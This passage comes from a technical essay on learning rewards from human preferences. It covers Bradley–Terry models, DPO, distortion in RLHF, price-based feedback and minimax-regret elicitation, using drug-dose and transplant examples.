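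The formula makes sense for some judgements. People comparing two weights by hand make more mistakes when the weights are close, so the share of correct answers gives some indication of the difference in weight. The formula fails when some comparisons are harder than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that it also fails when both comparisons are easy. Nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with obviously dangerous medical advice, so the formula gives the two gaps about the same size.

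Whitfill and Slocum add that preference data sets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the share of raters who prefer a response is unknown. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but the reward gaps it learns then depend on which pairs it treats as similar. A pair with one recorded choice, taken alone, looks unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry reward gap for a unanimous preference is infinite. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore pushes the probability of the losing response towards zero when a preference is unanimous.

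### Raters with different needs

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what the scores mean when raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. They call these reasons *hidden context*. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families.

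Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each well-off student and gives 20 to each poorer student. If 80% of users are well off, the average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of raters prefer the response without it, so the response without it scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. This difference would be the same whether mentioning the grant gave each poorer student 2 units or 2,000.

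Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda score, the average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. In effect, the method replaces the value each person places on a response with the response's position in that person's ranking. If a person places middling value on most responses, the best and worst ones count for less than they would in an average of the values. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think this is always bad, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

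The scores rank responses by average value if hidden differences between people affect every response in the same random way. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used a public data set in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They then tested the model on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

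| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both kinds of comparison trades helpfulness against harm, and the mix of data influences the rate, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Judging a response by the 0.01-quantile of its range of scores penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. This more than halved the share of harmful choices without reducing agreement on helpfulness. The test covered only the reward models' choices between prepared responses, so a chatbot trained with these scores might behave differently. The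 designer still has to choose the quantile.

### How far average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much users can lose when a developer sees only their comparisons. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number β sets how sensitive choices are to differences in value. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

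Take β = 5, at which a user picks the better response 99.3% of the time if one is worth 1 and the other 0. Suppose there are many possible responses, and users value them as follows:

| | 20% of users | 80% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Each other response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The 20% almost always choose A. The other 80% only slightly prefer the alternatives, so they still choose A about 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The data make all the responses look equally good, although A is worth two and a half times as much as the others on average.

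Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. More data of the same kind would not help. A method that recorded several choices by each user might do better, because it could notice that the people who choose A once tend to choose it again.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, the distortion for β = 5 is above 2.53 and at most 6.4. But developers do limit this, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

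We can adapt their proof to an example with three responses and β = 10. Two users in 10,000 value response B at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, so A is worth about 500 times as much as B on average. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins about 2.5 times in 10,000, because of the few users who value it, and A only 2.2 times. If all but a tiny share of the comparisons involve C, the reward model therefore scores B above A. Now suppose the original model almost never gives C, and the limit on training keeps it from learning to. Training then leads it to give B rather than A. As with the lethal drug that changed the Borda winner, a response the model almost never gives determines which of the others it gives.

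These are worst cases, and the 500-fold loss requires comparisons that concentrate on responses the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the model itself. Their measure also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's. Average welfare is undefined without an assumption like this, but we cannot use comparisons to check whether it is true.

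### Training without a fitted scale

Some methods use the probability of winning directly instead of converting it into a Bradley–Terry score. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes one that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains the language model to maximise the average chance that raters prefer its response to one from a fixed policy, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues derived this method from a general formula that can apply any increasing function to the probability of winning, P. Using ln(P/(1 − P)) leads to DPO, while leaving P unchanged gives their method, identity preference optimization.

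This is the pairwise-win criterion with the fixed policy as the reference lottery, so it also has a trade-off. Suppose the fixed policy gives each of two responses half the time. The response that 99% prefer beats the policy with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 0.99 = 0.745, and the other beats it with probability 0.255, a gap of 0.49. For a preference that 60% share, the gap is 0.10. One corrected spelling mistake therefore makes up for four dangerous doses instead of eleven. This is better, but only because the method gives less weight to near-unanimous preferences. It still uses no information about the harm a wrong dose does.

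The trade-off changes again if each pair appears only once in the data. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that identity preference optimization then aims for the same gap between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, whether the preference was strong or weak. For example, a pair where the rejected response has a spelling mistake gets the same target gap as a pair where it recommends a dangerous dose.

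*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, the same solution that Gilbert and colleagues used for the three dice. The main reason for doing this, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that human preferences can run in a circle, which no set of scores can represent.

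Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons, even when there is a limit on how far the model can move. This is a strong argument for it over RLHF when raters differ. But at β = 5, users may still get only about 40% of the best average value under this guarantee. Nash learning would also leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer the response without it, and it has the same exchange rate of 4.9 between the spelling mistakes and the doses. It avoids errors from fitting scores, but it counts how often people prefer a response, as the pairwise-win criterion does.

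### The case for asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer would most prefer if its only data is which of two responses to a prompt is better. They conclude that developers should ask raters how much better a response is.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts, one asking for a drug dose and the other for a birthday message. Suppose the first model gives the safe dose but misspells a word in the message, while the second gives a dangerous dose but writes a perfect message. A hospital and a greetings-card company agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they provide identical comparisons. But the hospital prefers the first model, and the company, whose customers never ask about drugs, prefers the second. An algorithm that receives the same data from both must make the same choice for both, so it picks the wrong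 model for one of them.

This is correct and applies to every method above, but it doesn't show that raters must supply numbers. If the hospital compared the two *models*, its choice would show which error it considers worse, and that choice is also purely ordinal. The standard gamble works in the same way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) supports this approach. It analyses how to infer a person's trade-off between two kinds of mistake from their yes-or-no decisions, and finds that the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Comparisons of responses to a single prompt don't reveal this trade-off because raters never have to give up one thing for another.

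Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?", and the price was 6.34. In another, both responses explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the price was 0.13.

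Money has a consistent unit, but using it introduces assumptions. The method treats a $5 improvement as worth five $1 improvements, and rescales each rater's prices so that all raters' prices vary by the same amount. Rescaling prevents a rich rater from outweighing a poor one, but it also removes any real difference in how much the responses matter to them. A rater who doesn't recognise a dangerous dose won't offer much to correct it either.

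Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of prices contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it is more sharply peaked than the model's curve. This is weak evidence, because the curve describes how one choice varies between raters or occasions, and the gaps for thousands of different pairs need not follow the same shape.

### Results with stated prices

To use the prices, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that it trains the gap between two responses to match the stated price. They compared the modified version with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

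The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured a model the rater liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the price-based choice was at least as good as the alternative 92% of the time, and DPO's choice 33% of the time. This is good evidence that the prices contain information about trade-offs that the comparisons lack, although the order alone was enough in most of the 401 cases.

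In another experiment, an existing reward model replaced human raters. Training on the exact gaps between its scores produced an average reward 50% higher than training only on which option in each pair scored higher. The advantage came mainly from pairs with large gaps. But the same reward model supplied the training data and scored the results, so the gaps contained none of the errors that people make when they name a price.

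The last experiment used the real prices to train Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

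The price-trained model lost more on style than it gained on substance, a trade its designers wanted. Whether the trade was good depends on how much more substance matters, which the price weighting takes from the raters' own prices. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost the vast majority of their contests. The experiment suggests that prices can direct training towards more important errors, though the practical benefit looks modest so far.

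### Grades between an order and a number

Raters can also grade their preferences, for example as "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises the usual ways of using such grades, which add a fixed margin for each grade or give stronger preferences more weight in training. Developers pick these margins and weights by intuition. The paper treats the grades as ordered categories and learns the boundaries between them from the data. On new comparisons, the method's predictions were within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test.

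The distances between grades depend partly on the curve the model assumes, as with the ordered-probit model for film ratings. Grades contain more information than simply choosing the better response, but raters may use the same grade, "much better", for a response that corrects an ugly sentence on one prompt and for a response that prevents a poisoning on another.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared training image generators on the full scores of several images with training them only on which image was best. The full scores did better on all five measures. The paper suggests that the gaps between scores help, but the winner-only version also discarded the order of the remaining images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of the order. The images also already had numerical scores, so the test doesn't show whether people can supply useful ones.

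### Goals that no reward can express

Preferences might still express goals that rewards cannot. In an example of unacceptable risk that Colaço Carr and colleagues adapt from Jensen, there is a best policy even though no reward function can express the preferences. The theorem behind this result assumes a complete ranking, without cycles, of all lotteries over courses of events with a fixed maximum length. It also assumes *consistency*, which means that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, mixing the same third lottery into both never makes B's mixture worse than A's.

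Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows the mixing to turn a preference into a tie. In a medical version of the example, a doctor ranks treatments with no risk of death by their average benefit. She ranks every risky treatment below all of these, and compares risky treatments only by their risk of death. She prefers a complete cure to a partial one, but regards them as equally good if each carries a 1% risk of death. This ranking satisfies consistency, and so do priority rules.

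The program can find the best policy by working backwards, choosing the best last action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on. Consistency guarantees that improving a later part of the plan never makes the whole plan worse. Without it, there may be no policy that is best at every stage. Maximizing the median causes this problem for the doctor, who plans a cautious treatment before a test and wants to switch to a bold one after it.

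The theorem therefore supports learning directly from preferences when the aim is something like absolute priority for survival. But it assumes a ranking of lotteries, and raters usually compare single responses or single courses of treatment. The program needs either comparisons that include risks or a rule for ranking the lotteries that raters haven't compared. The doctor in the example has already said how to treat risks of death, since she refuses any such risk when a safe option exists.

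The theorem also requires that people can compare every pair of lotteries. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) drops this requirement. It gives each course of events a list of numbers, so that it can represent courses that a person can't compare. One course is better than another only if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one.

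Finding the shortest such list is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of courses grows. A longer list is easier to find, but the distances between its numbers are still arbitrary. Drago and colleagues' simplest method numbers the courses by rank, which brings back equal spacing once a program averages those numbers. They also define a way to compare policies using only the preferences. But when a person can't say which of two outcomes is better, there will be some policies that neither the person nor the program can rank.

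## Specifying an objective when only part of the trade-off is known

A hospital may be sure that one cure can't make up for a death but not know how many cures would. The designer can keep every reward scheme that fits what the hospital knows instead of guessing at one. The designer can then find which decisions are the same under all of these schemes and ask the hospital about the others.

### The set of admissible rewards

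Let a cure score 1, death score 0 and staying ill score an unknown number u. The order of the outcomes implies only that u is between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is *admissible*. A gamble that cures with probability p and otherwise kills has an expected score of p, so it breaks even with staying ill when p equals u. For every p between 0 and 1, the order alone leaves open whether the gamble is better than staying ill.

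Suppose an expert says that it takes at least two cures to offset a death. The exchange rate is u/(1 − u), so u must be at least 2/3. The hospital can now reject a gamble with a 60% chance of a cure, whatever the exact value of u. If the expert adds that nine cures would be enough, u is at most 0.9, and the hospital can accept any gamble with more than a 90% chance of a cure. These bounds don't settle whether to accept gambles with between about a 67% and a 90% chance of a cure.

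The same method works with more than three outcomes, though there are more unknown values. Each judgement about a trade-off rules out some combinations of values. To check whether one policy is at least as good as another under all the remaining combinations, a program uses linear programming to find the one least favourable to the first policy relative to the second. If the first policy does at least as well there, it does at least as well under all the others, so the comparison doesn't require the true values.

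### Minimising the largest regret

Sometimes the program has to act even though nobody can supply more information. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) proposes *minimax regret*. A policy's regret under a reward scheme is the value of the best policy under that scheme minus the policy's own value. Its maximum regret is its largest regret under any admissible scheme, and the program chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

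Suppose u lies between L and H, and p is also in that range. Treating is most regrettable if u turns out to be H, when it loses H − p. Leaving the patient ill is most regrettable if u turns out to be L, when it loses p − L. Treating therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

p > (L + H)/2.

With only the order known, L is 0 and H is 1, so the program accepts the gamble when p exceeds 1/2. The expert's first judgement raises L to 2/3 and the threshold to 5/6, which is five cures per death. On a scale where death is 0 and a cure is 1, a gamble with an 80% chance of a cure has a maximum regret of 0.2 for treating and about 0.13 for not treating, so the program does not treat the patient. Whatever u is, treating would have been better by at most about 0.13.

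The threshold of 1/2 depends on which two outcomes have fixed scores, as well as on the order. Suppose we score a cure as 1, staying ill as 0 and death as −d, where d can be any positive number without changing the order. The possible regret from treating then has no limit, so the program never accepts the gamble. Both versions allow the same preferences, since d = u/(1 − u), but they measure regret in different units. The unit is the gap between death and a cure in the first version, and the gap between illness and a cure in the second.

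The choice of scale matters less when the expert gives both a lower and an upper limit. If it takes between two and nine cures to offset a death, minimax regret gives a threshold of 0.78 on the first scale and 0.85 on the second. Minimax regret is therefore a reasonable way to choose a threshold when the range is narrow, but a poor substitute for more information when the range is wide.

Regan and Boutilier compare it with *maximin*, which selects the policy with the best worst-case value and which they consider too conservative. In the example, however, maximin can lead to a reckless choice. When death is 0 and u could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst case for a patient who stays ill is a u close to 0, so maximin selects a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cure.

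### Mixed policies and several policies

The thresholds above assume the program must either treat or not treat. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that when neither option is sure to be better, randomising can lower the maximum regret. For the gamble, the best probability of treating is (p − L)/(H − L). If u is at least 2/3 and p is 0.8, the program treats 40% of patients and lowers the maximum regret from 0.13 to 0.08. Randomising protects the hospital's average result against a wrong guess about u, but few patients would want a lottery to decide whether they get a drug that might kill them.

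If u differs between patients, it makes more sense to prepare several policies and choose between them later. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) divides the possible versions of a task into a few groups and finds a minimax-regret policy for each. It proves that the best division into groups also gives the best set of policies. A single gamble needs only two policies, one that treats and one that doesn't, with treatment going to patients who find illness bad enough to accept the risk.

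### The cost of the calculation

Minimax regret is easy to calculate for one gamble but hard for a long task. Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game in which the program picks a policy, and an opponent picks the admissible rewards and rival policy that maximize the program's regret. The program adds the opponent's picks to a list, finds the policy whose maximum regret over the list is smallest, and repeats until no new pick would give a higher regret.

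Finding the strongest challenge takes the most computation because it requires a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier found exact solutions feasible only for small tasks. Letting these variables take fractional values made the calculation much faster, and the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10% in their tests.

Other researchers first look for the policies that are best under at least one admissible reward scheme, since the program can ignore the rest. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses a list of these policies to speed up the search for the minimax-regret policy. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy approximate a similar list before asking the user anything, then narrow it down by asking about preferences.

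### Questions that can change the decision

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to choose which questions to ask. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least a certain amount, which an interviewer can rephrase as a standard gamble. Most of the questions are about rewards that are still very uncertain and that would be collected often by the current policy or by the alternative that could outperform it the most.

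They tested this on 20 random tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program found a policy with no remaining regret after fewer than 100 questions, although the total width of the reward ranges was still 68% of its starting value. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 16%, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the rewards didn't affect which policy was best, so the program didn't need to narrow their ranges much.

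A larger test, on allocating computing resources between servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations. But the simulated user always answered correctly. Regan and Boutilier point out that a real person may confuse the immediate reward for a state with the value of what it leads to. A doctor might rate remission highly because it often leads to a cure, and the program would then count the cure twice.

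*Interactive value iteration*, which Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, introduced, asks for comparisons between collections of outcomes instead. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates the value of the best policy from each state, looking one step further ahead each time. The interactive version knows only the order of the rewards, so it records how many of each grade a policy would collect. To compare two actions, it does the following:

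1. It checks whether one action's rewards dominate the other's.
2. If neither does, it checks whether the earlier answers already settle the comparison.
3. If they don't, it asks a human tutor which collection is better, and rules out the reward schemes that disagree with the answer.

For cured, ill and dead, one possible question is whether one cure and one death are at least as good as two patients staying ill. If a tutor says yes, u is at most 1/2. Our expert has already said that u is at least 2/3, so the program wouldn't need to ask this. It would need to ask whether four cures and one death are at least as good as five patients staying ill, because the answer depends on whether u is above 0.8.

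Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the task, but it can still be too many for a person. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, made three changes to reduce it. Their program considers all the actions before asking questions, because it doesn't need to compare two actions if a third beats both. It then starts with the questions likely to rule out the most reward schemes, and it allows small errors in the early rounds, when its estimates are still rough.

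| Average number of questions | Allocating computing resources | Helping a person with dementia wash their hands |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 189 | 170 |
| Waiting before asking | 109 | 115 |
| Also choosing the order of questions | 87 | 78 |
| Also tolerating early errors | 66 | 71 |

These were also simulations, with a tutor who never made a mistake. In further tests on random tasks, Gilbert and colleagues found that the number of questions depended much more on the number of reward grades than on the number of states. A designer can therefore save people effort by using fewer grades, as long as they still separate the outcomes that matter.

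### When the answers contain mistakes

If a program treats a tutor's answers as certain, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward scheme. In *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier treat answers as evidence instead. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes the tutor is more likely to make a mistake when two collections of rewards are close in value. The program estimates the rewards from all the answers so far and asks again only when the estimates leave it unclear which collection the tutor would prefer.

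In simulations with up to 500 states, the program consulted the tutor in fewer than about one in five comparisons, and on average lost under 1% of the value compared with always asking. But each run had 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so asking about even a tenth of the comparisons would mean at least 10,000 questions, far too many for a doctor. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to handle mistakes than as a way to save people's time.

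*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical number of questions on 26 people. Each participant compared pairs of possible results for the whole US heart transplant system. The results differed on six measures, including the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. Participants were weighing several objectives, not grades of one outcome, but the method is similar because each answer rules out some sets of weights.

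Participants answered an average of 40 questions, with a range of 17 to 74. Ten further questions tested whether the estimated weights predicted their choices. They did so correctly 76% of the time, or 80% excluding pairs that participants called too close to decide. Many of the errors were on close pairs, where choosing the wrong option makes little difference by the person's own standard.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy for allocating hearts. In a simulation based on 2019 data, their policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement over current policy didn't depend on the detailed weights. The participants came from academic communities,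 and patients might have chosen different weights.

### Checking a policy that has already learned

A designer who already has a trained policy can test how much it depends on the rewards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains why this matters for programs that learn from existing medical records. These programs can't safely try new treatments, so the reward function strongly affects what they learn to do.

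The simplest test is to train the program several times with different admissible reward schemes, then compare the numbers of patients cured, ill and dead. The expected rewards aren't comparable because each scheme has its own scale. The schemes must also imply different exchange rates between the outcomes.

To compare two finished policies when there are three outcomes, we only need to try the lowest and highest allowed values of u, because the difference in expected reward is linear in u. Retraining also requires trying some values in between, since a third policy may be best only there.

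Clinical trial researchers make a similar check. *The DOOR is open* (Hamasaki, He and Evans, 2023) describes an analysis that scores ordered outcomes from 0 to 100 and repeats the comparison with different scores. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* recommends running this analysis alongside a pairwise comparison of patients.

*Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* applied such scores to 123 intensive-care patients with a drug-resistant infection. After weighting, 20.4% of patients died on the combination and 29.8% on the single drug, while 9.7% and 2.6% survived with a relapse. If survival without a relapse scores 100, death 0 and survival with a relapse 100u, the combination leads by 2.3 + 7.1u points, which is between 2.3 and 9.4 for every admissible u. But the study found no significant difference under any of its three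 scoring schemes. More patients would help much more here than closer agreement about the value of avoiding a relapse.

*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) studies uncertainty about who benefits from a treatment. Suppose half of patients recover and half die, with or without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. We can't tell which from a trial, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug, so the share who benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Zhang and colleagues use a minimax regret rule, which is to treat if the midpoint of this range, 25%, is above a threshold that the designer sets.

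Their rule needs fewer numbers than scoring every possible change from one outcome to another. But it groups patients the drug kills with patients it doesn't affect, so the designer can't give the deaths extra weight.

### A practical order of steps

Take the harsh drug (70% cured, 10% ill, 20% dead) and the gentle one (60% cured, 40% ill) again. A hospital that knows only that a death needs at least two cures to offset it could proceed as follows:

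1. **Check dominance.** The gentle drug dominates no treatment, so the hospital can drop no treatment from the list wherever the gentle drug is suitable. Neither drug dominates the other.

2. **Compute the implied exchange rates.** Compared with the gentle drug, the harsh one produces 10 more cures and 20 more deaths, or half a cure per death. The hospital has already ruled this out, so it can choose the gentle drug without knowing u. Now suppose some patients are allergic to the gentle drug. For them, the harsh drug offers 3.5 cures per death compared with no treatment, which is better only if u is below 7/9. The answer could still go either way. For a longer course of treatment, the designer should also count how often each reward occurs.

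3. **Show the rates to those affected.** *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* reports that trials comparing patients by ranked outcomes have mostly relied on clinicians for the ranking, although patients and doctors differ on which events matter most. Numbers of patients are easier to judge than a value of u. The hospital can show 70 cured, 10 ill and 20 dead beside 100 who stay ill.

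4. **Ask the decisive question.** The hospital needs to know only whether people prefer the first of these results to the second. It should describe the actual risk of death, since the exchange rate people accept may depend on it. Asking again in different words helps to catch mistakes. If patients disagree and each can decide for themselves, the hospital can follow each patient's answer. If it must use one policy for everyone, it also has to decide how to combine the answers.

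5. **Record the answer.** If the patients refuse the harsh drug, the hospital has learned that u is at least 7/9, so a death needs at least 3.5 cures to offset it. The record should give this range, who answered and which treatments they compared. If a later drug offers three cures per death, the hospital can reject it for similar patients without asking again. If it offers six, the hospital has to ask a new question.
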